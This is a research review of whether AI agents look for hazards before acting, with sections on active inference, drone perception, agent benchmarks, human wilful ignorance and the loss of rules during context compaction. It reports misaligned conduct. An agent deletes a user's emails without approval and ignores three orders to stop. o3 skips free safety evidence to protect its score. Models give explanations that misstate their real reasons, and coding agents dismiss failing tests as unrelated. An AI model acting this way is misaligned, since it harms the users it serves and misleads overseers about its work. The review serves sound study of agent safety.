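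The first term can still reward an agent for not seeing. Suppose the designer gives the corridor robot a strong preference against alarms by setting P(o | C) to 0.001 for an alarm and about 0.5 each for a clear reading and a blank. If only the approach is scored and p = 0.1, G is about 0.98 for the slow approach and about 0.69 for the fast one. The robot chooses the lower G, so it approaches fast and gets a blank reading, because the preference against alarms outweighs the information it would gain by going slowly. Cooper and Velasquez avoid this by replacing preferences over observations with rewards for what happens in the world.

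### Whether one weight fits every task

Cooper and Velasquez prove that, with that change, minimising expected free energy is the same as planning for the ordinary reward plus a bonus of one point per nat (about 1.44 bits) of information gained. The proof covers tasks in which looking and moving leave the hidden facts unchanged. They argue that the weight of the bonus needs no tuning.

However, the effect of the bonus depends on the units of the reward. In the corridor at p = 0.01, a slow approach yields 0.05 nats of information, far too little to make up for the 1.06 points the robot would lose by slowing down. If the designer divides every payoff by 100, the loss shrinks to 0.011, the bonus stays at 0.05, and the robot slows down. In a test on 100 random two-state problems, the weight of one was close to the best for reward in 9% of problems when the agent planned one step ahead and in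 32% when it planned three.

The bonus had mixed results in the other experiments. In the tiger problem, it made almost no difference. An agent that received only the bonus, with no reward for opening the right door, did no better than chance at choosing the right door. In a task with four hidden payoffs, the untuned bonus raised success from 70% to 87% and increased the reward. Giving the bonus a weight of 100 raised success to 99.8% but lowered the reward, because the agent made more than 12 inspections per game.

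In the task closest to looking for hazards, an agent inspected eight components, each with a 30% chance of being faulty. It lost 50 points for a missed fault and 5 for a false alarm. Raising the weight on the information bonus from 0 to 1 and then to 5 increased correct diagnoses from 73% to 88% and then to 95%. But the agent missed about as many faults (0.07, 0.08 and 0.10 per run), and its reward fell. Without the bonus, nearly all its mistakes were false alarms, so the extra information mostly corrected the less serious errors.

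A designer can instead require the agent to gain a minimum amount of information. In *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026), a cue at the end of a dead-end corridor reveals where the reward is. An agent minimising expected free energy never visits the cue, because the detour delays its goal too much. With a high enough minimum, the agent visits the cue on every trial. But a fixed minimum is hard to set for rare hazards. A requirement of 0.3 bits makes the corridor robot slow down at p = 0.1, but at p = 0.01 the robot can learn only 0.08 bits.

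A bonus for gaining information can't make a robot slow down if its model leaves out the effect of speed on its sensors. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) starts from the result that in a common family of models with fixed sensor noise, every action has the same expected information gain. Suppose a robot's estimate of a distance has a variance of 1, and the robot measures that distance once. If it assumes a noise variance of 1 at every speed, it expects to gain 0.5 bits however fast it drives. If it knows that the noise variance is 0.1 at low speed and 10 at high speed, it expects to gain 1.73 bits by driving slowly and 0.07 bits by driving fast.

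### Noise and false confidence

Many curious agents earn a reward for prediction error, on the theory that whatever they predict badly is worth studying. Such an agent can get stuck watching television static because it will never learn to predict it. According to *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), this kind of curiosity fails completely once the world contains noise.

Static earns the robot no bonus for information about the spill, because it doesn't change the robot's belief about the spill. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a related remedy, rewarding improvement in the agent's predictions. But a reward for learning how the world works eventually runs out. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) shows this for its own information term, which vanishes once the agent's model matches the world. A robot that already knows that one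 corridor in a hundred has a spill would earn no such reward for checking whether this corridor has one. The bonus therefore has to reward learning about the present situation.

A bonus for certainty can also reward a robot for being wrongly certain. Suppose the robot trusts the broken sensor described earlier, which always returns "clear". Each slow approach at p = 0.1 then lowers the robot's uncertainty by 0.38 bits and earns the bonus, though the robot has learned nothing. Cooper and Velasquez tested a milder error, in which agents misjudged their sensors' accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. Overrating a sensor did more harm than underrating it, because the agents stopped looking too soon.

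The operator can fix this by scoring the robot's beliefs against the truth. One such score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability the robot gave to what was there. If the robot's beliefs are correct, this score averages to the negative entropy, so the robot has the same reason to look.

| What the robot does | Average score at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Looks with a working sensor | −0.08 |
| Doesn't look | −0.47 |
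| Looks with the broken sensor and trusts it | −0.67 |

The operator has to know the truth to compute this score, which is easy in a simulator and hard in a real building. Araya-López and colleagues mention a simpler version for medical diagnosis, in which the agent earns a reward if its final guess is right. For rare hazards, that reward would have to penalize a missed hazard much more than a false alarm, or the robot could earn a high reward by always guessing "no spill".

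### A drone that moves its own camera

Malczyk, Kulkarni and Alexis (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation*, tested an information bonus on a task with real collisions. They trained a drone to fly to a goal through a cluttered corridor. Ten times a second, its policy sets the drone's velocity and turning rate and points its depth camera. The drone's reward has four terms:

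- a reward for getting closer to the goal;
- a penalty for jerky movements of the drone or camera;
- a penalty for every small cube of space within 40 centimetres of the drone that is occupied or that it hasn't yet observed;
- in one version only, a bonus for every cube it observes for the first time.

Training took about two hours in a simulator. The simulator's full map determined the bonus, so the drone couldn't earn it through false confidence.

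The study compared nine versions. Some had a fixed camera and others a movable one. Some had a local map, which recorded what the drone had recently seen within about a metre. Some had a sight rule, which let the drone fly only in directions its camera currently covered. The table gives the results with 30 obstacles.

| Version | Reached the goal | Crashed | Share of the space observed |
|---|---|---|---|
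| Fixed camera | 65.3% | 32.4% | 26.5% |
| Fixed camera, sight rule | 71.5% | 19.6% | 24.0% |
| Fixed camera, map | 85.5% | 4.8% | 29.6% |
| Fixed camera, map, sight rule | 86.0% | 5.1% | 28.3% |
| Movable camera | 83.2% | 16.3% | 41.5% |
| Movable camera, sight rule | 94.9% | 2.7% | 41.2% |
| Movable camera, map | 95.4% | 2.6% | 43.4% |
| Movable camera, map, sight rule | 95.0% | 2.5% | 42.6% |
| Movable camera, map, information bonus | 94.3% | 2.9% | 63.4% |

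The bonus made the drone observe much more of the corridor but did not make it crash less often. The crash rate was slightly higher with the bonus than without it, both with 10 obstacles (1.1% against 0.7%) and with 20 (2.3% against 2.2%), though differences this small may be chance. The bonus rewarded the drone as much for observing a cube of empty air in a far corner as for observing one in its path.

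The map and the sight rule improved safety far more. With a fixed camera, adding the map cut the crash rate from 32.4% to 4.8%. With a movable camera, the sight rule cut it from 16.3% to 2.7% without a map or a bonus. Like a shield, the rule forbids the drone to fly where it can't see, so the drone has to look where it wants to go.

The penalty for unobserved space close to the drone works like an information reward limited to hazards, since the drone can reduce it by looking before it moves. This may be one reason drones with movable cameras looked around even without the bonus. The experiment doesn't show how much the penalty contributed, because none of the comparisons isolates it.

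In a simulated train station, the drone observed about 61% of the space with the bonus and 47.5% without it, and reached its goal about equally often either way. Malczyk and colleagues then flew a real drone using the policy trained with the bonus. At a T-junction, it pointed its camera down the side branch before turning. A drone with a fixed camera and the sight rule got stuck in the same corridor. After the researchers removed two panels to make more room, it reached the goal but hit an obstacle on the way. They didn't fly a real drone with a movable camera and no bonus, so the flights can't separate the effect of the bonus from the effect of the movable camera.

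## Whether language-model agents check for hazards before they act

A language model can act on the world if a program gives it tools, such as commands for reading files, searching a database or issuing a refund. The program runs each command the model writes and returns the result as text, and the model then writes its next command. This loop closely fits the POMDP, with the true condition of the files, accounts and machines within the agent's reach as the hidden state and each tool result as an observation. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) writes the agent's policy as π(aₜ | cₜ₋₁), where aₜ is the next action and cₜ₋₁ is the context, meaning the user's instruction followed by every earlier action and result. The context serves as the belief state, but the model is not guaranteed to derive correct probabilities from it, so an agent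 can act without taking account of a warning in its context.

A software agent can usually gather information, such as by reading a file or running a test, without changing anything. Unlike the corridor robot, which had to slow down to see, it needs only a few seconds and some computing. It should look before almost any action that is hard to undo. On Windows, for example, a folder can contain a junction, which is a link that makes another folder's contents appear inside it. An agent that deletes everything in the first folder may also destroy the contents of the second. Listing the directory first would reveal the junction. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports an accident involving such links.

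### People who would rather not know

People sometimes choose not to learn how their actions affect others, even when finding out is free. In an experiment Dana, Weber and Kuang published in 2007, one participant divided money with a stranger. Option A paid the participant $6 and the stranger $1, while option B paid each of them $5. When participants knew this, 74% chose B. In another version, a coin flip decided whether the stranger's two payments were swapped, and participants could find out by clicking a button. About half didn't click. When the payments hadn't been swapped, so that A still left the stranger with $1, only 37% chose B.

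Even a click takes some effort, so Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, had participants open one of two folders, one that revealed the stranger's payments and one that didn't. Both options took the same effort, but 53% still chose not to look. The share choosing B fell from 78% when everyone knew the payments to 22% when they could avoid knowing. That experiment had only 54 participants, half of whom made the choice, but the effect also appears in *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), which pools 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. In that analysis, 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it.

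Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, distinguish three possible reasons: people expect to look bad to others, they think the usual norms apply less strictly, or they expect to feel guilty. A language model might behave similarly even if it doesn't feel guilt. Models learn from human writing, which is full of such excuses, and training that punishes harm only when the model knew about it would reward ignorance, as the logged-hazard rule did. If models behave like these people, they should check for hazards less often when finding one would oblige them to act, even if checking takes no extra time or effort.

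### An offer to inspect

Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, built a benchmark called SAFE to test this. Each scenario puts the model in a professional role, such as a clinical director about to launch an emergency triage assistant. Before the launch, the model must answer INSPECT or SKIP to indicate whether it will inspect a validation report, and give its reasons in a few sentences. If it skips, the system launches at once. If it inspects, it receives a finding and then chooses to halt, launch anyway or launch with a partial fix. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and halting earns nothing.

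The 900 scenarios combine five fields of work with every combination of the following:

- a 10%, 40% or 70% chance that the inspection will reveal a problem;
- four levels of severity, from a mislabelled setting that affects nobody to an error rate 34% above normal for a protected group;
- an inspection price of 0, 10, 30 or 60 points, or an "Extreme" condition in which asking for the evidence may lead to a review that cancels the project;
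- a named report on offer, a report that may exist somewhere in the records, or a pile of background records that may contain something relevant.

Four models each ran every scenario five times. The table shows the share of runs in which they inspected an available report.

| Model | All runs | Negligible severity | High severity | 10% chance of a problem | 70% chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
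| o3 | 48% | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% | near 100% | 60% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |

Severity had the largest effect on how often the models inspected. Higher prices made every model except Opus inspect much less often, while the stated probability had a weaker effect. How the evidence was presented made no difference in 74–97% of matched scenarios. Models that inspected mostly responded well to what they found. When the finding called for a halt, o3 halted in 88% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 94%, and the two Claude models in every case.

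### When skipping paid

A model that skips an inspection isn't necessarily careless. Let q be the stated probability of a problem, and suppose that a system with a problem always fails after launch. A model that skips the inspection has an expected score of 100(1 − q) − 150q points. A model that inspects, and halts if it finds a problem, has an expected score of 100(1 − q) points, minus the points deducted for inspecting. Inspecting therefore raises the expected score only if the deduction is less than 150q points.

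| Chance of a problem | Value of inspecting | Prices worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 10 |
| 40% | 60 | 10 and 30 (60 breaks even) |
| 70% | 105 | 10, 30 and 60 |

The prompts don't give the probability f that a problem would make the launch fail. With f included, the value of looking falls to q(250f − 100), which reaches zero when f is 0.4. Below that, looking is worth nothing, because launching with a known problem earns more than halting. f should be close to zero for the mislabelled setting, which needs no fix before launch, so looking is worth nothing there.

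By this calculation, much of the skipping was reasonable. If severe problems always cause failure, skipping earns more in only two of the fifteen combinations of probability and price (13%), those with a 10% chance of a problem and a price of 30 or 60. o3 skipped in 11% of high-severity runs, so all of its skips could have been in runs where skipping earned more. Sonnet skipped in only 2%, so it must often have paid more for an inspection than it was worth in points. Opus inspected in 85% of the runs where the problem was negligible. Even if it always inspected when inspection was free and in the Extreme condition, it must have paid for useless information in at least three quarters of the other runs. For severe problems, a model may have good reason to overpay, since the points leave out the harm to patients and customers.

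Tafveez emphasises how little the stated probability mattered, which these payoffs partly explain. If medium and high-severity problems always cause failure and milder ones never do, then across the four numeric prices, raising the probability from 10% to 70% should increase inspections from half of all cases to all of them at the two upper severity levels and change nothing at the two lower ones. The average rise would be 25 percentage points. The three models whose inspection rates had room to rise increased them by 13 to 21 points, which is somewhat too little. o3 also inspected slightly less often at 70% than at 40%, which no value of f would justify.

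To find what drove individual decisions, Tafveez edited scenarios in which a model had skipped the inspection. Removing the price made the model inspect in 91–100% of cases, and raising the severity did so in 79–100%. Raising the probability to 70% changed 66% of Opus's decisions, but only 9% of o3's, 19% of GPT-5.5's and 30% of Sonnet's. The models' explanations didn't reflect this difference. Sonnet mentioned the higher probability in more than 90% of its new explanations. In cases chosen for their sensitivity, replacing loose background records with a named report that might exist changed 48–80% of decisions, but only 20–68% of the explanations mentioned it. An agent's explanations may therefore mislead an operator about when it will inspect.

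### The price of looking and the burden of knowing

A further experiment separated the price of an inspection from the duties that a finding creates. It used 50 scenarios, some chosen because models had previously inspected less in them.

| Condition | o3 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking is free, no duty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Looking is free, but the model must fix any problem it finds, which may delay or cancel the project | 40% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
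| Looking costs 60 points, no duty | 18% | 33% | 32% | 72% |

All four models always inspected when doing so lost them no points and carried no other conditions, in line with the theorem. They inspected much less often when there was a 60-point deduction for it, but with that deduction, inspecting raises the expected score only when a problem is quite likely and severe.

The duty to fix problems had little of the deterrent effect that the human experiments would predict. It didn't deter GPT-5.5 or Opus when inspecting lost them no points. When inspecting lost them 60 points, the duty raised the inspection rate from 33% to 47% for GPT-5.5 and from 72% to 92% for Opus, even without any mention of cancellation. Tafveez suggests that a duty may make an inspection seem like standard procedure rather than optional. That would also explain why three of the models inspected almost every time in the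 Extreme condition, which threatens the whole project.

o3 is the exception. Once a finding might delay or cancel the project, it passed up free information in 60% of runs. When Tafveez removed the mention of delay or cancellation but kept the duty, o3 inspected in 86%. Tafveez concludes that o3 was mainly protecting its payoff and not avoiding the duty itself. For the people whom a faulty system would harm, this distinction matters little. A model that would halt after a serious finding anyway loses nothing under such a rule, so only minor problems could justify o3's caution about looking. Its incentive resembles that of the logged-hazard robot, which did better by keeping its log empty.

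None of the explanations for skipping the check described ignorance as useful. The language model that classified the explanations had to consider that label first, so a more common label did not replace it. But a model can act on a motive that it doesn't state, as the edited scenarios showed.

SAFE's main weakness as a guide to behaviour in deployment is that the prompt names the check, states what the model gives up by running it, and asks whether to run it. The question suggests that there may be something to find. The models also make only a single decision, for imaginary points, and may recognise that they are being tested. The results show how models weigh a check they are offered, but not whether they would think to check without being asked.

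### When the agent has to think of the check

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to decide for themselves what to check. Its benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance, healthcare and smart-home control. In a typical case, a customer wants a refund for a duplicate charge. The agent has tools for looking things up and tools for acting, but nobody tells it which facts to establish first.

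An agent can issue the right refund without checking that the charge was a duplicate, and a test of the outcome alone would count this as a success. Lin and colleagues instead keep an Evidence Ledger, which records what the agent has established before each action, along with the source and the item it concerns. Reading that charge C1 was $49.99 does not establish the amount of charge C2, even if the two are equal. A program then compares the ledger with a list of required facts that is hidden from the agent.

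In 86 of the cases, the agent only has to judge whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action. In another 175, it should investigate and then do nothing. A further 131 cases call for one action, and 264 call for several connected ones. Lin and colleagues ran five models, each in two harnesses (the software that runs a model's tools and manages its context). The table shows each model in the harness associated with its family.

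| Model | Judged a proposed action correctly | Fully succeeded in single-action cases | Acted too soon | Stopped too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7% | 60.3% | 38.8% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.5% | 52.7% | 45.8% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.5% | 61.1% | 38.9% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.9% | 58.8% | 37.3% | 21.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.7% | 32.1% | 66.9% | 62.9% |

"Acted too soon" is the share of attempted actions in single-action cases that came before the agent had all the required evidence. "Stopped too soon" is the share of no-action cases in which the agent correctly did nothing but didn't finish its investigation. Like the corridor robot that takes the detour without looking, such an agent does no damage but can't explain why it was right to hold back.

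Once an agent had gathered all the evidence, it completed the single action correctly at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten combinations of model and harness. Most failures in the single-action cases came from the search for evidence rather than from misusing evidence the agent already had. In these cases, moving GLM-5.2 from its own harness to the shared one changed the kind of failure but hardly changed the overall failure rate. It acted too early much less often, but failed to act at all much more often.

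Part of the gap between judging and doing could come from differences between the cases, so Lin and colleagues gave three of the combinations the same 100 cases in both forms. These judged 95–99% of the proposed actions correctly but succeeded in only 28–52% of the cases when they had to do the work. Doing the work is harder in several ways, because the agent also has to work out what action to take. In another test, the agent received a proposed action in both forms and had to fetch the evidence in only one. The gap was then about 5 points for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in their own harnesses. It may have been smaller because seeing a proposed action helps an agent work out what to check. Agents may also often be able to decide correctly on partial evidence, and this test scored only the decision.

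The rates of acting too soon don't measure how often agents do harm, because an agent that omits a required lookup has acted too soon even if its refund is correct. A single-action case requires between six and seven lookups on average, and an agent that checks five facts out of six counts as a failure just like one that checks none. Lin and colleagues had people check 300 of the program's verdicts on whether the evidence supported an action, and the reviewers disagreed with only five, so the verdicts are reliable.

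Lookups didn't lower an agent's score in SafeActBench, although agents had a limited number of them and ten minutes per case. A stated penalty therefore can't explain the missing checks there, though it could in SAFE. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted SAFE's offer to inspect in 96% of runs, while Claude Opus 5, a later model, acted too soon in 39% of its attempts in SafeActBench. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a model that accepts an offer to check may still fail to check when no one offers.

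### Seeing the evidence and carrying on

An agent also has to respond to what it finds, even when it finds nothing. In 43 of the single-action cases, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable. Agents built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash then acted less often, but still acted in about half of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they called the tool that should have returned the record, though not necessarily before acting. A missing record, like the fast corridor robot's blank reading, is not evidence that acting is safe, but the agents often behaved as if it were.

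Telling the agents that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect, and neither did telling them that the task was urgent. But they acted much less often when the person making the request claimed to have checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. The three agents then acted in 6, 10 and 6 of the 43 cases, down from 23, 20 and 23. One might have expected this reassurance to have the opposite effect. Perhaps it drew their attention to the gap, or made them suspicious.

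Agents can also ignore evidence in plain view. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in the environments where agents worked. In one set of everyday tasks, such as managing emails and calendars, the help text described a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b saw this text in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%. In a set of command-line tasks, three models came across a file with the solution in about 80% of runs and opened or ran it in 37–50%.

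This is weaker evidence about hazards than it may seem, because a planted solution is an opportunity rather than a danger, and an agent might reasonably leave it alone because using it would be cheating. But the influences that Engländer and colleagues identified would probably also affect whether agents follow up warnings. In the command-line tasks, gpt-oss-120b followed up a solution it had found 18% of the time, which rose to 46% when it reasoned more before each step. Agents given a dedicated editing tool were less likely to follow one up, perhaps because they started editing instead of looking around. Training on a narrow set of tasks had a similar effect, as a model trained on the everyday tasks used the solutions planted in them in 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3% for a model trained on the more varied command-line tasks. Instructions to explore before acting also improved results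 on the original tasks, which had no planted solution, by 2.6 points on average.

The newest models in these studies are also poor at noticing their own earlier mistakes. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten coding agents 73 software features to build in stages, with each stage extending the agent's own earlier code. Hidden tests checked every stage, but the agents never saw the results. An undetected bug is a hazard because new code that relies on it is likely to fail too. The agents completed the first stage correctly in 62.7% of runs and ended with a fully working feature in 28.5%.

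After a stage had failed, the agents worked through the next one without noticing the earlier error in 94.9% of cases. The figure was 95.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 95.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 wrote the best code of the ten agents, passing 83.6% of first stages, but was no better than average at noticing when its code was wrong. When agents did notice an error, they repaired it in 34 of the 50 stages.

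The agents ran their own tests, but passing them was little evidence that the code was correct. When an agent's last test passed, its code passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.4% across all stages. If an earlier stage had failed, a passing test was misleading, since only 24.5% of such stages passed the hidden tests. An agent that bases its tests on a misreading of the instructions is in much the same position as the robot that trusted its broken sensor.

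Failing tests had little influence either. In 367 stages the agent's last test failed, and in 321 of these (87.5%) the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or older than its changes. Some of these explanations may have been right, because 45.2% of the stages that ended on a failing test still passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. The agent could have checked by running the same test on the code from before the stage began, but it did so in only 23 of the 321 cases. Wang and colleagues assigned these labels by majority vote of three language models, and a human reviewer working independently agreed with more than 90% of the labels for noticing errors and for dismissing failures.

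### Checks that run before the action

Because warnings in the prompt don't reliably make agents check for hazards, some researchers have separate software do the checking. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a small program that checks each shell command before it runs, confirming that the syntax is valid, that the tool exists and that the tool accepts the options given. On 9,930 commands, the program caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones. When it abstained on one ambiguous type of option, false alarms fell to 7% and it missed no additional errors. The checks for valid syntax and an existing tool caught half of the errors on their own, with no false alarms. A typical check takes less than three milliseconds, so an agent would save almost no time by skipping it.

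Many invalid commands would have failed with an error message anyway. Actions that go wrong silently are more dangerous, and Althoubi studied these in edits to program files. When an agent specifies the lines to replace by number and the file has since shifted by one line, the edit corrupts the file without any error 99.1% of the time. If the agent instead quotes the code it wants to replace, and the program requires an exact and unique match, a mistaken edit fails and the agent can try again. A program that checks the match and rejects uncertain matches made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials. Quoting the old code makes the edit itself a check on the file, because the edit goes through only if the file still looks as the agent believes it does.

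Neither program checks whether the action is a good idea. A command to delete a folder passes every check if the syntax is correct, whatever the folder contains. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* describes a method that holds back any action that would change something. The agent identifies observable facts that would show the action to be wrong, and the method tests for them before the action can run. For a deletion, one such fact might be that the folder contains a junction. Like the shield in the corridor, this method prevents the agent from acting without checking, but it can only test for mistakes that the agent thinks of.

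Checking everything would be slow, and some facts aren't worth checking. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that remembers a customer's address from sixty days ago. It might reasonably use the address for routine documents but confirm it before shipping something valuable. Suppose the address has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check costs 1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time, and declining to ship costs 10. The agent should ship without checking if a lost parcel would cost less than about 31, and check first if it would cost between 31 and 720. Above 720 it should decline without checking, because even if a check confirmed the address, there would still be a 1.2% chance that it was wrong. Similarly, a large enough crash penalty made looking pointless in the corridor.

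The program AMV-Guard estimates how likely each remembered fact is to be wrong and runs a check only if the result could change the decision. Its developers tested it on 640 simulated cases, many with memories that had become false, and ran each case three times.

| Method | Average cost of checks | Actions allowed | Harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 0 | 100% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
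| Check everything | 1.98 | 62.7% | 28.0% | 74.6% |
| Fixed rule with the same information | 1.84 | 38.8% | 6.8% | 72.3% |
| AMV-Guard | 1.22 | 44.2% | 7.0% | 73.9% |

Checking everything still left a good deal of harm, probably because the cases included unreliable checks and facts that no check could confirm. AMV-Guard reduced harm much further at a lower checking cost, but it blocked more than half of the proposed actions, so much of its safety came from declining to act when the evidence wasn't good enough. Compared with the fixed rule, calculating the value of each check reduced the cost of checking by about a third but didn't reduce harm. In a second environment, a simpler version reduced the cost by 21% but completed slightly fewer tasks.

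Another approach is to change the agent's ordinary tools. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents written guidelines and tools designed to prevent common errors. Across eleven kinds of misbehaviour, the average rate fell by 52% for one agent and 32% for another, and both completed more of their tasks. One of the eleven covers both failing to read files a task requires and reading files it doesn't require, so a fall in that rate could mean that an agent read more of the required files or fewer of the unneeded ones.

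## How language-model agents lose warnings and rules they had already received

During long tasks, language-model agents can forget warnings they have found and safety rules they have received, because the harness periodically replaces their history with a short summary. Three studies from 2026 measure how often rules disappear this way. There is much less evidence about the loss of warnings that agents found themselves.

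### The context window and compaction

A language model remembers nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to send it everything it needs each time. The context window limits how much that can be. Its size is a number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe the loop that most popular agents share:

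1. The harness adds the user's message to the history, which begins with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of tools.
2. If the history fits in the context window, the harness sends all of it to the model.
3. If the history is too long, the harness compacts it first, usually by having a model write a summary that takes its place.
4. The model replies. If it requests tools, the harness runs them, adds the results to the history and returns to step 2. If not, the harness waits for the next message.

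Harnesses typically compact when the window is 90–95% full. Some do it sooner, because models reason less well over long inputs.

After compaction, the full history usually stays in storage but is no longer in the model's context. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that, with a history of 800,000 tokens, a fresh 100,000-token summary would take Claude Fable 5 about 26 minutes and cost about $13, and the model would have to write a new one for every query. Agents therefore keep the old summary, and the next compaction summarises it along with whatever has happened since, so a rule missing from one summary stays missing unless someone states it again.

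The summaries are also very short. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that compaction shrank histories of 100,000 tokens by a factor of 182 on average. Summaries of longer histories were hardly any longer. In one setting, gpt-oss-120b wrote 672 tokens to summarize a history of 10,000 tokens and 857 to summarize one of 100,000. The second summary had to cover ten times as much material in only slightly more space, which left less room for any given rule.

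### Why rules drop out

The model has to write the summary without seeing the user's next request, so it has to predict what will matter. Summarization prompts mostly concern the task. Anthropic's published compaction prompt, for example, gives continuity as the purpose and lists "the state, next steps, learnings etc." A rule against deleting emails without approval fits none of these categories, and the agent can continue the task without it, but not in the way the user wanted.

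In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) propose this as an explanation, and their data from real coding sessions fit it. They checked whether 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction appeared in the next summary. The summaries left out 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

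Asking a summariser to keep rules helps, but many are still lost. The prompt in Salle and colleagues' experiments asked for constraints that should persist, and the models still dropped many. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the summariser to preserve every standing constraint. In long chats, the share of rules that survived rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another.

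A summariser that keeps whatever usually helps with the next step will tend to leave out rules, as it does rare hazards, because a rule matters only if a forbidden action comes up and looks useful.

### Is a rule a safety-relevant fact?

A rule is often an agent's only evidence of a hazard. If a user wants to approve every deletion, deleting without approval is harmful, and the agent knows this only from the user's instruction. A company's rule against emailing outsiders may rest on a confidentiality agreement that the agent has never seen.

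Some of the 15 rules that Wang and colleagues wrote for their tests have nothing to do with safety, such as using metric units or ending every reply with a fixed sentence, so their overall figures mix important rules with trivial ones. The summarisers did not keep the important rules more often, and the open-weight ones tended to keep preferences, such as the one for metric units, more often than rules about how to work or what actions to take.

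### Whose act is it?

Some harnesses cut the oldest messages. The model does nothing here, so if only its own choices count as the agent's actions, the loss resembles a sensor failure.

More often, the harness decides when to compact and the model writes the summary. Leaving out a rule is then perception-reducing, because the model could have included it, usually in a few dozen extra tokens. Salle and colleagues also mention newer systems, such as SelfCompact, in which the model decides when to compact as well.

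Tirmazi and colleagues define the agent as the whole application, including the code that triggers compaction. By that definition, the agent is responsible for the loss in all these cases. What the model itself did still matters for fixing the problem, since better training can improve a summary but can't stop a harness from deleting old messages.

### The deleted inbox

The best-known case happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. Yue had given OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, access to her email. In a post quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, she says she asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked on a small test inbox, and Goldman (2026) reports in *Fortune* that it had done so for weeks. But her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and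 Yue says the agent lost the instruction.

It then started deleting. Yue's screenshots show her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing and telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03. The agent kept going and added a comment to its code that it should "keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the computer to stop it, and later called the episode a "rookie mistake".

Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails.

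This explanation is Yue's, and another user suggested instead that the agent had other instructions telling it to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find beforehand, but might have missed some. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after three orders to stop. In the loop described above, the harness takes a new message only after the model stops requesting tools, so Yue's messages may have been waiting unread. This is a guess about how OpenClaw worked that evening.

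### Recreating the incident

Wang and colleagues tested the same situation in an experiment. They gave gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails, most of them from the archive of the bankrupt energy company Enron, and asked it to suggest deletions but not delete anything until told to. The inbox held about 157,000 tokens, and the harness compacted the history once it passed 100,000 tokens, using OpenClaw's compaction prompt. A scripted user then told the agent to continue but never approved a deletion.

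| | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the user repeating the rule | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%), so losing the rule seems to have made deletion much more likely. However, the effective sample is smaller than 100 because the sessions used only 20 different summaries. The researchers continued each summary five times with slightly different wording, such as "Continue" or "Go on".

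The last row suggests that there were problems besides the missing rule. In one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails. An agent with that summary has a reason to delete even if the user repeats the rule. In another session, the agent asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

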